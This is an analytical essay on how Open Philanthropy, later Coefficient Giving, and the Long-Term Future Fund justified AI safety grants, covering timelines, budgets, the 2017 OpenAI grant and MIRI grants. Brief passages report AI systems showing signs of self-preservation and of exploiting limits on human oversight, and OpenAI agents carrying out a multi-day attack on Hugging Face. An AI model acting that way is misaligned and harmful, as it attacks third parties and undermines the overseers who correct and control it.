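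In Cotra's case, forecasting was visibly linked to how she spent her time. She had managed grants for technical safety research, but in 2024 she decided to focus on tracking AI capabilities and planning for the possibility of transformative AI within a few years, according to Berger (2025) in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*. Cotra, Davidson and Carlsmith all left in 2025. In Coefficient Giving's March 2026 letter, Berger wrote that the organisation had benefited hugely from their work. He also described a large gap between a good theoretical paper and a funding plan, and said that rebuilding a research team to inform grantmaking was a possible priority for the year. His example was a paper about using AI labour for safety work, but a forecast would presumably also have to be turned into a funding plan before it could change a budget.

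Senior staff still publish personal views. In April 2026 George Rosenfeld, the deputy director for global catastrophic risks, wrote to his family and friends about why he thought AI could transform the world in the coming years. Coefficient Giving published the letter in May as *A Personal Letter from George Rosenfeld on Transformative AI* (2026) because, it said, more people should be having such conversations. The letter shows what someone with influence over grants believed that spring, but he wrote it to introduce newcomers to the subject, not to explain the organisation's spending.

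### Catching up on technical research

In March 2025 Berger admitted that Open Philanthropy had been too slow to expand its support for technical safety research. It had committed roughly $50 million to this research in 2024, about half of it for better tests of what AI agents can do. He blamed the delay on the difficulty of hiring qualified senior people and on disappointment with the results of earlier technical grants. Open Philanthropy had failed to find an experienced outsider to run the programme, and Peter Favaloro took it over in late 2024.

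Berger also thought staff had been slow to notice that AI progress was changing the value of safety research. Researchers had long predicted that advanced systems might try to preserve themselves or exploit the limits of human oversight, but they could do little more than argue about it until systems became more capable. Large language models had begun to show suggestive signs of such behaviour, so researchers could now test specific predictions and try out countermeasures. Berger expected this to become easier over the next few years. Each dollar could therefore buy more useful research, whether transformative AI was five years away or thirty.

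Answering a question after his 2017 talk, Dewey said that, in his experience, much safety research first needed a certain level of AI capability. He gave this as a reason to doubt that safety and capabilities were in a simple race. Eight years later, Berger used a similar point to explain why the budget should have grown sooner.

Favaloro's team had by then published a call for proposals covering 21 research areas, on which it expected to spend about $40 million over five months. Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025) combined forecasts, results and general progress in its argument. Staff predicted that 2025 would bring the most capable AI system in history through "the same steady progress", without any spectacular breakthrough. They reported that many researchers and developers expected human-level AI within a decade. They also noted that AI agents could match experts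 on the bar exam and on GPQA, a benchmark of difficult science questions, and could do some realistic tasks that take people a few hours, but still failed at many tasks that an expert could finish in a day. They concluded that it was prudent to prepare for AI that could automate most of knowledge workers' tasks "in just a few years".

These passages explain the team's research aims better than they explain the $40 million. The team wanted to find safety techniques for agents close to human level, as well as techniques that would still work for systems far beyond it. Staff thought the latter would need fundamental research. They acknowledged that such research often takes years or decades to yield anything practical, but thought there might be enough time for it to matter. They had substantially more money available if the applications were good enough, and described the call as partly an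 experiment to learn how much demand there was.

Coefficient Giving reports that technical grants rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, spread over more than 200 grants. (The 2024 figure is slightly lower than the one in Berger's earlier review.) Berger said the call for proposals contributed to the increase. The team had also changed its approval process to move faster.

The delay suggests that progress in AI was not enough by itself to raise spending, which by Berger's own account should have risen sooner. Progress made the research more attractive, but Open Philanthropy also needed someone to run the programme, a list of projects it wanted and a quicker way to approve them. Matching each year's grants with that year's best AI systems would miss this lag.

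Political opportunities seem to have mattered less to the increase. Berger thought governments had shown less appetite for AI safety policy in 2024 than in 2023. California's governor had vetoed a safety bill, discussions in the US Senate had produced no meaningful legislation, and an organised lobby against regulation had appeared. He contrasted this disappointing year for policy with the growing success of technical research, which might have made technical grants look better. But he did not say that Open Philanthropy was moving money out of policy work for that reason.

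### What the organisation told other donors

In autumn 2025 Open Philanthropy published a three-part series on AI. In *Why We Fund Both Progress and Safety*, Berger and Oehlsen argued that safety is a form of progress and that continued innovation depends on it. This argument applies to almost any powerful technology and doesn't depend on a forecast of when advanced AI will arrive.

In *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, Berger and Oehlsen listed what had changed in AI since 2015. AI had advanced quickly enough to make benchmarks obsolete, and agents could do some computer tasks unsupervised. Spending on AI data centres had passed $200 billion in 2024, nearly ten times the 2015 figure. Users of Metaculus, a forecasting site, put the median date for AGI at June 2033. Experts agreed more about the worst risks, some misbehaviour that had been theoretical was appearing in real systems,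 and governments had begun to compete over AI.

Berger and Oehlsen took their date from a public forecasting site rather than a staff member, perhaps because outsiders would find it more persuasive. They also wrote that the 2016 estimate of 10% had rested partly on the rate of progress at the time. This fits the posts from that year, although it leaves out Karnofsky's technical advisers. Berger and Oehlsen used the changes to explain how Open Philanthropy chose what to support, but not to justify a particular budget. For example, if companies can't fully predict what a new model will be able to do, a funder has good reason to pay for tests of dangerous capabilities.

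The last part, Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), was written for other donors and came out while the organization was still called Open Philanthropy. Berger and Liz Givens, the director of partnerships, wrote it, according to an Open Philanthropy newsletter (2025). They began by reporting that AI systems were outperforming human experts on virology tasks relevant to making new pathogens, and that GPT-5, then OpenAI's newest model, had reached the company's "High" risk threshold for biological and chemical misuse.

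One argument in the documents drew on a recent survey in which domain experts and experienced forecasters estimated that the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic would increase fivefold by 2028 if an AI system matched top virologists on certain troubleshooting tests. Within months, frontier models had reached some of those capabilities. The result mattered because forecasters had already estimated how much such capabilities would raise the risk. It was evidence of danger, but it didn't directly imply anything about when AGI would arrive.

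Berger and Givens said these developments left a "narrow window of opportunity" for donors. But most of their reasons for wanting more donors concerned who provides the money. They argued that policy groups gain credibility from supporters who fit their political context, and that many organisations don't want most of their money to come from one source. New funders could also correct Open Philanthropy's blind spots or support groups that Good Ventures had chosen not to fund. They also considered the field short of money, estimating that philanthropists gave about 20 times as much to limit climate risks as to AI safety and security. They claimed that outside donors could typically find opportunities two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety grants.

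The intended readers may explain some of the difference from the review published in March. In accounting for Open Philanthropy's own spending, Berger had written at length about hiring problems and mistakes. Appeals to donors naturally feature vivid results, and this one gives those problems a single sentence. Berger and Givens also wrote in October that AI progress had increased political appetite for safety advocacy, whereas the March review had stressed a decline from 2023 to 2024. These accounts can both be true over different periods, but a donor who read only the appeal would have come away more hopeful.

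### From an open question to a larger budget

In several documents from 2025 and 2026, staff linked a decision to shorter timelines. One is a 2026 hiring post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*.

| Document | What staff wrote about timelines | What they connected it with |
|---|---|---|
| Berger, March 2025 | Timelines "have seemingly shortened" | An open question: whether to advise Good Ventures to spend "significantly faster" |
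| Coefficient Giving, March 2026 | Leaders were paying "more focused attention" to short timelines | A new planning team and more urgency across programmes |
| *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, 2026 | "As our AI timelines shorten" | More staff time for filling gaps that no good applicant had proposed to fill, and the closure of a call for proposals |
| Coefficient Giving, autumn 2026 | Transformative AI may come "within the next few years" | Larger and faster AI grantmaking |

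None of these passages gives an old and a new probability, or the share of any spending increase that the change accounts for. The link between timelines and spending is explicit by 2026, but outsiders could not use it to work out what the organisation would spend if its timelines moved by five years. In 2025, Berger had also said that a major consideration was whether Open Philanthropy could find projects able to absorb more money quickly and still use it well.

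The hiring post shows that shorter timelines can even slow some giving. Looking for people to start projects that don't yet exist takes far more staff time per dollar than responding to applications, and the team had to close a call for proposals to free up that time. It still expected around $1 billion of AI grants from Good Ventures that year.

Berger had been more cautious in his March 2026 letter, which named more capability results than any of the organisation's other recent strategy documents. Besides Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3, he mentioned Claude Code, a coding system that had helped to build another AI product, Claude Cowork, and a C compiler, a program that translates code into a form computers can run. He also cited Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities, which was still rising steadily. Epoch is a Coefficient Giving grantee, so the funder had helped to pay for some of the evidence that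 was changing its chief executive's mind. But Berger noted that extrapolating from past growth is how financial bubbles form, and joked that timelines seem to lengthen in summer and shorten in winter.

In the same letter, Berger warned that AI giving might not increase dramatically in 2026, although he had become much more convinced of fast progress and had described Good Ventures as eager to give faster. He hoped it would, but said staff might do more good by helping to create organisations that could use larger sums in 2027 and 2028, even if that meant giving less in the meantime.

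By September, Coefficient Giving was no longer cautious about the year's total. It had committed $352 million to AI work in August, slightly more than in all of 2025. It had approved $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. It had also approved $10 million to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman start an institute, 12 days after staff first spoke to him. A typical grant now needed approval from only one person besides its main investigator. Staff time was still the main limit on growth.

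The announcement's author, the head of AI and biosecurity grantmaking, is almost certainly Emily Oehlsen. She took over the AI programme in March 2025, which matches the author's 18 months in charge, and Coefficient Giving's staff page, *Emily Oehlsen*, lists the same responsibilities. Her first reason for urgency was shorter timelines. Her second, a possible wave of new philanthropic money, applied to the whole organisation, which was also giving significantly more to global health and farm animal welfare. Biosecurity grants had already more than doubled from the previous year's $65 million. Some of the increase in AI spending would therefore probably have happened even if nobody's timelines had changed.

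Forecasts have affected how she organises the work as well as its budget. Claire Zabel runs a team that plans for transformative AI within the next few years, while the other AI teams hedge across different timelines, so most of the staff are not relying on it arriving that soon.

Oehlsen based her case for urgency on forecasts and broad trends rather than on a recent hack. That summer, OpenAI agents had carried out a coordinated attack over several days on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. She mentioned the hack only because Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a safety laboratory due to receive more than $70 million over two years, had helped investigate it. Some of the larger grants may have been in preparation before the hack, and an AI system breaking into another company is clearer evidence of danger than of how soon transformative AI will arrive.

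## What reasons do Open Philanthropy's grant pages give?

A typical recent grant page on Open Philanthropy's website is two sentences long. In the first sentence of one such page, Open Philanthropy reports a $100,000 grant for Professor Samet Oymak's research on AI control (preventing harm from AI systems even if they try to cause it) and scalable oversight (supervising AI systems on work that people can't easily check). The second sentence places the grant within "our focus area of potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence". The page doesn't explain why staff chose Oymak or why they settled on $100,000.

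Larger grants often get equally brief explanations. Open Philanthropy used nearly identical wording for $2 million to Mila, a research institute, and said little more about a $6 million gift for the president of the RAND Corporation to spend at his discretion. It was just as brief about its decision to stop funding the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation, which received an "exit grant" of $1,866,559, enough for about a year of operations. Staff may have lost confidence in the center's work or expected other donors to take over, and the page is consistent with either.

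Vasco Grilo, a blogger on the Effective Altruism Forum, measured how common this is in *Should the main text of the write-ups of Open Philanthropy’s large grants* (2024). On 17 February 2024, he looked up the largest grant in each of Open Philanthropy's 30 funding areas, which cover all its causes, not just AI. He found that these grants averaged $14.2 million and their explanations averaged two and a half paragraphs. For 23 of the 30, the main text was a single paragraph.

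### Why staff stopped explaining every grant

Until September 2016, Open Philanthropy generally published an in-depth account of each grant. It made occasional exceptions to save staff time, or because a grantee was uncomfortable with what staff wanted to publish.

In *Update on How We're Thinking About Openness and Information Sharing* (16 September 2016), Karnofsky announced that Open Philanthropy staff had stopped writing in detail about every grant. He argued that GiveWell has to publish nearly all its reasoning because it exists to advise the public on where to donate. Open Philanthropy's mission was to give as effectively as it could and share what it learned, which didn't require explaining every decision.

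AI was one of his main examples of the drawbacks of publishing. His two posts that spring making the case for the cause had taken him more than 70 hours, and they gave only a broad outline. Because outsiders couldn't see the full case, few offered useful criticism, so publishing had become less valuable as well as more time-consuming. He also worried that some readers would think Open Philanthropy alarmist about technology, while others would think it overconfident and obsessed with technology.

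Karnofsky mentioned another change that may matter more to anyone looking for motives. Programme officers used to write one document that both recommended a grant internally and explained it publicly. After the change, they wrote the internal document and other staff wrote the public one. An older page could therefore be close to the text the decision was based on, while a newer one is a summary for outsiders.

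For grants without a detailed page, Open Philanthropy would still list the date, amount and recipient, and link to the relevant focus area to show readers the broader goal. The sentence about the focus area refers readers to the reasons for funding the cause but doesn't give the reasons for the particular grant. In rare cases staff would withhold even the basic facts, for example if these might reveal tactics to opponents.

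Commenters on Grilo's post disagreed about whether longer pages would be worth the effort. MathiasKB had seen some of Open Philanthropy's internal analyses and thought they were pretty good. He predicted that if staff published them, readers would find errors and accuse the organisation of incompetence. cata replied that GiveWell's detailed spreadsheets attract that sort of criticism and still make people trust GiveWell more. If MathiasKB's description is accurate, a two-sentence page may have a substantial analysis behind it, so its length is little indication of how carefully staff made the decision.

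### $30 million for a partnership with OpenAI

In March 2017, Open Philanthropy (2017) published one of its longer explanations, for a grant of $10 million a year for three years to OpenAI, then a non-profit. Staff wrote that they were explaining the grant largely because of its "size and unusual structure". Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board and, with one other director, oversee its safety and governance work.

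Staff expected most of the benefit to come from this partnership rather than from the money. They wanted to become closely involved with an industry organisation that was trying to build transformative AI, was advancing the state of the art and employed top researchers. They thought safety research would need such organisations to make it respectable and give it a good working environment, and that these organisations would also help shape policy discussions if transformative AI seemed close. Staff also hoped to learn more about the field and meet its leading researchers. Karnofsky planned to visit OpenAI about once a week and argue for alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), analysis of future policy problems and high-quality basic research.

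These reasons explain why Open Philanthropy chose OpenAI over a university laboratory. They rely on a judgement that OpenAI was among the leading laboratories. Staff wrote that they considered OpenAI and DeepMind the best fit largely because of the views of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers. They didn't support the judgement with a capability result or name any system OpenAI had built.

Staff explained the size of the grant separately, in a few notes, because they thought it would be "prohibitively difficult" to communicate their full thinking. In one note, they repeated that they were willing to spend a lot for a small chance of a very large impact. In another, they said the cause would matter disproportionately if transformative AI arrived sooner than expected, within 20 years. In that case, they thought it fairly likely that OpenAI would be extraordinarily important, with far more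 influence than organisations that worked only on reducing risk.

Dewey used similar reasoning in 2017 to choose work within the cause. Suppose, for illustration, that a funder sees a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years, and that a relationship with a leading laboratory would do 50 units of good in that case and 2 otherwise. The relationship's expected value is 6.8 units, 5 of which come from the early scenario. If the funder's probability dropped to 1%, the expected value would fall to about 2.5. A timeline estimate can therefore greatly change how much a grant seems to be worth.

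The other notes depend less on dates. Staff found it very hard to predict or plan for anything more than ten years away. They preferred working closely with OpenAI to funding a particular line of research because they thought it would help them respond to many possible situations. They also thought OpenAI's importance to AI as a whole would help them build a field able to respond to such situations. OpenAI had other sources of money, so Open Philanthropy wouldn't be providing an uncomfortably large share of its budget. That explains why $30 million was acceptable, but the notes don't show why that amount was necessary, since they would support $15 million or $50 million about equally well.

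Karnofsky had used the phrase "prohibitively difficult" six months earlier about Open Philanthropy's public writing in general, so it is weak evidence that staff were concealing something about OpenAI in particular. The remark shows that the stated reasons for the grant's size are incomplete, but outsiders can't tell whether the missing ones were about timelines, OpenAI's leaders or something else.

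Open Philanthropy ended its explanation by disclosing personal ties. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both OpenAI researchers, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister, Daniela. Dario Amodei was also one of the three advisers behind the 10% timeline estimate, and had since moved from Google Brain to OpenAI.

Two OpenAI employees were thus in the group of advisers that had helped persuade Open Philanthropy that OpenAI was one of the two best candidates. The page doesn't identify which advisers gave that opinion, or mention whether Amodei and Christiano recused themselves. It also reports discussions with safety organisations and other AI laboratories. The friendships could have biased the decision, but they could also have given Karnofsky unusually good information about OpenAI. Open Philanthropy's staff counted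 existing informal relationships between the two organisations as an advantage because they would make communication easier.

### Did OpenAI want the money?

Benjamin Hoffman soon criticised the grant in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* (2017), arguing that its price didn't fit its stated purpose. He noted that $30 million was only about 3% of the money OpenAI expected to have eventually, but disagreed with people who called the board seat cheap for that reason. If OpenAI had given up a seat without getting an amount of money that was meaningful to it, he argued, it must have been getting something else, most obviously Open Philanthropy's public support for OpenAI as a safety project. On his count, the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined, which is consistent with the organisation's own yearly totals. He thought this made the other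 grantees look less important.

In the comments, Hoffman argued that if the money allowed OpenAI to grow substantially, Open Philanthropy was expanding an organisation that he believed would increase the risk from AI. If it didn't, OpenAI's main gain was the endorsement.

A commenter called Aceso Under Glass, who disclosed a friendship with the closest link between the two organisations, thought Hoffman had ignored ordinary explanations:

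- OpenAI might have given Karnofsky a seat for nothing because it valued his advice, and asked for money so that it could more easily refuse other organisations.
- The money might have been for a particular project that the two organisations had good reason to keep secret.
- Open Philanthropy might have wanted to spend $30 million on AI and found no other organisation able to absorb it.

The commenter later said these possibilities were invented, not inside information. Another reader pointed out that pledges aren't cash, so $30 million might have mattered more to OpenAI than its share of the eventual total suggests. That reader also suggested the grant might be a three-year trial, with more money to follow if the partnership worked.

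Hoffman thought the first explanation was mostly true but filled in part of his own account rather than replacing it. He rejected the third because Open Philanthropy had written that the case for the grant depended on the partnership. He also noticed that most of the alternatives people had suggested to him, including in private, assumed that Open Philanthropy had substantively misled the public about the deal, while he was considering only the explanations it had given.

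Someone else doubted that Open Philanthropy's support would improve anyone's opinion of OpenAI's commitment to safety. Hoffman replied that he worried less about people who already followed the subject than about a donor who, a year later, might see Open Philanthropy funding OpenAI alongside the other safety organisations and infer that the experts agreed.

Open Philanthropy's staff had openly written that the money mattered less than the relationship, so a low price doesn't contradict the stated purpose. They also reported that OpenAI had first approached them about funding for safety research, and that they responded by proposing this particular grant. OpenAI apparently wanted at least some money at the start and didn't set out to sell a board seat, though it may still have welcomed the endorsement. A page written by the funder can't establish what OpenAI hoped to gain, even though OpenAI's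 staff reviewed it.

### What became of the board seat

Open Philanthropy had planned to ask whether the partnership had made a concrete difference to OpenAI's activities or to Open Philanthropy's own thinking. Outsiders can't easily answer either question, because board discussions are mostly confidential.

Karnofsky stayed on the board beyond the grant's three years. According to Loeber's *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board*, he resigned in autumn 2021, citing a potential conflict because Daniela Amodei, by then his wife, was helping to start the rival company Anthropic with her brother. Helen Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy, joined the board that September. Her work there doesn't show that she took over a seat reserved for the funder.

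Later arguments have been more about consequences than price. Critics think the money and visible support encouraged people worried about AI risk to work at OpenAI, and may have helped it advance faster. Defenders reply that OpenAI could have raised the money elsewhere, and that having a board member who pressed for safety was worth far more than $30 million.

In *Holden Karnofsky — History's most important century*, an early 2023 interview with Patel, Karnofsky said that part of the grant's purpose was to help with OpenAI's governance "at a crucial early time in their development". He agreed that faster AI progress was bad, other things being equal, because it left less time to prepare. But he didn't accept that OpenAI had been a negative force overall, and thought it had set some important precedents. His verdict on the grant itself is garbled in the transcript, so it isn't reliable evidence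 of whether he ranked the grant among Open Philanthropy's better ones.

His emphasis on the board seat matches the 2017 explanation. He didn't mention the 20-year argument, but Patel had asked about the risk of doing harm, not why the grant was so large. The bigger difference is that the 2017 page never discusses whether supporting OpenAI might speed up AI progress. Staff may have considered that risk and judged it small, or it may be part of the thinking they found too difficult to communicate.

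Karnofsky also had personal interests in the subject by the time he gave this account. In a forum comment, he said that his wife owned significant equity in Anthropic and some in OpenAI, and that he had not meant to suggest that his views were unaffected by the conflict. Fortune (2025) reported that he joined Anthropic's staff himself in January 2025. It's hard to say which way these interests would push him, since the OpenAI equity gains value if people think well of OpenAI, but Anthropic is its competitor.

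### Three grants to MIRI

Open Philanthropy first refused to give the Machine Intelligence Research Institute a large grant and then gave it one, so its grants to the institute allow a more direct test of what changed its mind.

In 2016, Open Philanthropy considered giving MIRI about $1.5 million a year for two years, enough to hire four to six more full-time researchers. It decided to give $500,000 for one year. Staff made the grant despite "strong reservations" about MIRI's research. MIRI (2016) announced it as the largest grant it had ever received.

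Most of that research belonged to an agenda called Agent Foundations, which dealt with the theory of how a highly reliable artificial agent would reason. Much of it concerned how to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that would take too much computation to check, a problem known as logical uncertainty. Open Philanthropy asked MIRI for its five best recent papers or results. Each of the first four had two reviewers, drawn from a group of four technical advisers: Christiano and the three behind the 10% estimate (Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt). Staff also commissioned reviews from eight academics, and Dewey spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda. Open Philanthropy had asked MIRI to favour papers by its newer staff, partly to avoid a conflict of interest over older work that Christiano might have contributed to. The OpenAI page doesn't describe any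 comparable precaution.

The reviewers mostly found the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive, though one paper was a clear exception. According to staff, the advisers thought the work as a whole was what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. MIRI had predicted that, whether or not it had made progress, reviewers probably wouldn't be impressed without much more discussion. The reviews were therefore weaker evidence against the research than they might seem. Open Philanthropy said it had found no compelling alternative way to judge the work.

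The advisers also strongly agreed that MIRI's agenda was especially unlikely to be useful if transformative AI arrived within 20 years through deep learning. Six months later, staff used the possibility of arrival within 20 years to justify a much larger grant to OpenAI. The same short timeline favored a laboratory that was building AI over a group of theorists. A funder who becomes more worried about short timelines won't necessarily give more to everyone in the field.

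Staff still saw several reasons to give MIRI some money. They were unsure of their own assessment, and Christiano, who had thought about the relevant problems the longest, was the most optimistic of the advisers. MIRI had described the difficulty of giving AI the right values when very few others were writing about it, and was starting a second agenda closer to mainstream machine learning. Its senior staff had also spent a lot of time on the review, and Open Philanthropy thought some payment for that time was appropriate.

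Open Philanthropy thought a case could be made for giving MIRI any amount from nothing to $1.5 million a year, and settled on the figure it felt would "most accurately signal our attitude toward MIRI". This supports part of Hoffman's argument. Open Philanthropy knew that people would read the size of a grant as a measure of approval, and chose at least one amount with that in mind. Someone very likely considered what $30 million would signal about OpenAI too, but that grant's page doesn't discuss it.

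In October 2017, Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years. *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* attributes the change largely to two developments. The first was that an unnamed machine learning researcher wrote a very positive review of MIRI's work on "logical induction", an approach to logical uncertainty. The reviewer was interested in AI safety, and both the field and at least one of Open Philanthropy's close advisers considered them outstanding. Staff had not previously found anyone comparable who was so excited about MIRI's research. The second was that Open Philanthropy had since made several more AI grants, so a large one to MIRI no longer risked looking like an outsized endorsement. These included the grant to OpenAI, although the page doesn't name it.

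Neither development concerned timelines or a capability result. Logical induction is theoretical work, and it mattered to the grant because of an expert's opinion of it. It had been the fifth item under review in 2016, but only Dewey and Christiano had assessed it, because it was still unpublished and MIRI had asked staff to keep it confidential. Most of the technical advisers' opinions and arguments still left staff sceptical of MIRI's research. Staff had become more confident only that the research had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable", which is enough for a funder that accepts frequent failure in pursuit of large successes.

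The reversal was also smaller than it appears from the totals. The new grant came to $1.25 million a year, less than the $1.5 million a year that staff had turned down, though it covered a longer period.

By 2019 the explanation had shrunk to a few sentences. Staff wrote in Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* (2019) that they saw the pros and cons much as before, and that a committee had set the amount by combining its members' judgements.

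| Grant to MIRI | Amount | Main reasons given for the amount | Use of timelines or capability results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $500,000 for one year | Disappointing reviews, weighed against uncertainty about them and MIRI's earlier contributions; the signal the amount would send | Advisers thought the research unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years |
| October 2017 | $3.75 million over three years | One very positive expert review; less worry about seeming to endorse MIRI | None |
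| February 2019 | $2,652,500 over two years, including money added that November | The committee's combined judgements | None |

A committee's combined figure has no single reason behind it. Its members could have had quite different opinions about timelines or MIRI and still produced the same number.

### Which grants got a long explanation

When Karnofsky ended the practice of explaining every grant, he wrote that staff would focus on grants that were especially representative of their thinking or otherwise interesting and helpful to discuss. The long pages on OpenAI and MIRI seem to have been written more because the grants were interesting or helpful to discuss than because they were representative. Staff explained the OpenAI grant because it was so large and unusual. They wrote about MIRI at length in 2016 because its work was hard to assess and they expected donors to want a frank opinion.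 These pages are therefore not a good guide to why Open Philanthropy made smaller grants, such as $100,000 to a professor.

Grant size alone doesn't predict the length of an explanation either. Of the three grants to MIRI, the smallest had by far the longest explanation, presumably because staff had to justify both funding a group whose research they doubted and not giving it more. Staff could refer back to that assessment on later pages.

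This selection probably makes arguments about timelines look more common in grant decisions than they were. A $30 million grant to a company-like laboratory needs an unusual justification, and the chance of early transformative AI was part of it. An ordinary research grant may not need such a justification, although staff could still have discussed timelines before publishing a two-sentence page.

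Grantees also review the pages, which adds another filter. This practice goes back at least to the August 2015 grant to the Future of Life Institute, whose staff saw the text before publication, according to GiveWell. Some short pages were reviewed too. Open Philanthropy recorded that both the grant's investigator and the grantee had reviewed a brief page about a $100,000 grant to AI Impacts, a group studying strategic questions about AI risk.

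The 2016 MIRI page remained critical even after MIRI's staff had seen it. It said some of them had behaved unprofessionally and described MIRI's communication as undiplomatic. It also linked to MIRI's own comments on the reviews, so readers could compare the two sides. The OpenAI page has no similar list of reservations. Open Philanthropy's staff wrote that they had once disagreed with OpenAI's emphasis on distributing AI widely, but were no longer aware of any clear disagreements. They may have had fewer doubts about OpenAI, or been more reluctant to publish doubts about an organisation whose board Karnofsky was about to join.

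The policy change also complicates comparisons over time. Open Philanthropy explained most of its grants in depth until September 2016, by which time it had made few AI grants. It explained far fewer in depth afterwards, as its AI giving grew. Mentions of timelines could therefore have become less common on its grant pages while staff were discussing timelines more.

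## What reasons do the Long-Term Future Fund's payout reports give?

In early 2019 Oliver Habryka, a manager of the Long-Term Future Fund, warned donors that some of his explanations for grants would be hard to follow. He thought he could have given arguments that were easier to defend in public, but he wanted to explain "the actual models that drove my decisions". By then Open Philanthropy was mostly publishing short summaries, which were less ambitious.

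Habryka and his colleagues wrote mostly about what applicants had already done, who vouched for them and what they would do without the money. They also admitted many doubts. The date when advanced AI might arrive plays little part in most of these explanations, even in some for grants to study AI timelines.

### How the managers chose and explained grants

In 2019 the managers combined independent votes with discussion. The manager most enthusiastic about a grant then wrote the explanation if they had time. The managers published their reasons before the grants were final, because the Centre for Effective Altruism, which hosted the fund, still had to check that it could legally and practically make each grant.

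The Long-Term Future Fund's review process changed as the fund grew. It received 211 applications in 2020 and 878 in the year to March 2023, after its chair, Asya Bergal, began letting people apply at any time. In *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*, Bergal (2023) wrote that by then most applications went to only one manager, with her as a second reader. She said the fund's culture had gone from a "lively epistemic forum" to a "solitary grantmaking machine". Managers could still put a disputed application to a vote.

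When several managers voted on a grant and the most enthusiastic one wrote the explanation, readers learned little about why the others had agreed. A manager who decides almost alone can explain the decision more fully, but by the time managers commonly decided this way, Bergal had stopped requiring them to write reports.

The managers disclosed some conflicts of interest. Evan Hubinger did not vote on a 2021 grant to Adam Shimi, a researcher he was mentoring. Bergal, who also worked at Open Philanthropy, told readers that her views weren't her employer's. Her two roles matter because Open Philanthropy provided about 45% of the fund's money in 2022.

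Grantees, and sometimes other people, saw the text before publication. Linchuan Zhang wrote the longer explanations in the 2024 report, and the managers who had investigated the grants reviewed what he wrote. A senior safety researcher who saw a draft strongly disagreed with his praise for one project. Zhang published the objection alongside his own view and admitted that he lacked the expertise to settle the disagreement.

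The reports also became shorter and came out later. The one on late 2021 didn't appear until August 2022. In *December 2021 grant recommendations*, Bergal, Habryka and colleagues attributed the shorter explanations to a larger number of grants and managers' lack of time.

A long delay lets managers learn how a project turned out before they explain why they funded it. For the disputed project, the fund had paid Logan Smith $40,000 every six months for two years. Zhang writes almost entirely about the result, a method for finding interpretable features inside language models, and its similarity to research that the AI company Anthropic published later. He explains why he was pleased with the grant in 2024, but doesn't say what the managers had expected when they made it.

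### What they wrote about particular applicants

In 2019 Habryka recommended a grant to Alex Turner, a PhD student who wanted to spend more of his time on alignment. Turner was working on "impact measures", ways of defining how much an AI system changes its surroundings so that designers can limit the change. Habryka thought this work was very unlikely to make much progress on what he saw as the core problems. But he admired how Turner had gone about it, and researchers he trusted were excited about it. He thought that without their endorsement he wouldn't have recommended the grant, or would have recommended a smaller one.

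Four years later Habryka recommended $220,000 for Turner's next year of research, though he still disagreed with its direction. He thought the fund's grants to Turner were probably among its best in recent years. Turner had produced more insight than Habryka expected from an approach he had thought fruitless, and Habryka wanted to reward work that proved him at least partly wrong. If his account is accurate, this is an unusual case of a funder supporting research despite disagreeing with its direction.

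Another manager recommended Anand Srinivasan in the same 2019 round because his research looked promising and because the manager learned a lot about AI safety whenever they talked. The two had co-founded a software company, where Srinivasan managed six engineers. The manager disclosed this relationship, a possible source of bias, and left it to MIRI researchers to assess the quality of Srinivasan's work later.

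Some managers tried to estimate the cost of what their grants bought. In 2021 the fund gave Sören Mindermann, a PhD student at Oxford working on AI forecasting, $41,869 for things such as home office equipment, meal replacements and a cleaner. Adam Gleave estimated that $20,000 a year could give such a student two to eight more productive hours a week, at roughly $50 to $200 an hour. He would gladly pay $50 for an hour of a typical junior safety researcher's time, lean towards paying $100 and lean against paying $200. For a particular person, these amounts could vary by a factor of four in either direction.

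Gleave also wrote that he would generally prefer to fund people before they started a PhD, since someone already in one was likely to stay in the field anyway. But he thought the fund could rarely change whether talented people did a PhD, because most of them could find the money elsewhere.

Zhang, Parikh and colleagues (2024), in *May 2023 to March 2024*, described a $40,680 grant towards Gabriel Mukobi's master's degree at Stanford. He had excellent grades, alignment research experience and a record of leadership, having started the university's AI alignment group. Some fund managers doubted his proposed research, but thought this mattered less in a grant meant to build his skills. They judged him better at directing his own work than the median graduate of MATS, a programme that pairs new alignment researchers with mentors. They also thought a degree would involve less personal risk than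 independent research, though he might get less relevant mentoring.

By the time Zhang described the grant, Mukobi had received offers from four of the six PhD programmes he had applied to. He had also finished early and didn't need all the money.

The managers didn't always agree. One strongly supported a $99,330 grant to Alignment Ecosystem Development, which maintains websites and other infrastructure for people interested in AI safety. The grant passed a vote, though two other managers who examined the application closely weren't convinced. They worried that the group was running too many projects, and that newcomers who met AI safety through mediocre websites would think less of the field. Habryka wasn't especially enthusiastic about any single project, but had heard of many people benefiting from the group's help.

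Zhang and colleagues explained that the fund tended to approve a grant if one manager was very excited about it and the rest were more neutral, because strong individual enthusiasm seemed more likely to indicate a big success. One manager could therefore give a convincing explanation for a grant even if the others had considerable doubts.

### Where AI progress came into it

Srinivasan's grant is one of the few for which a manager named a famous AI system. Srinivasan wanted to prove what particular AI systems could and couldn't represent internally. The manager used AlphaGo as an example of a system whose "thoughts" covered only positions and future moves on a Go board, and so could not include a plan to take over the world. The manager did not cite AlphaGo's victories as evidence that AI was advancing quickly. A sentence about "fast takeoff" is similarly ambiguous. Takeoff is the period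 in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, and it could be fast whether it began in 2025 or 2060. The manager worried that one dangerous system could cause human extinction during a fast takeoff.

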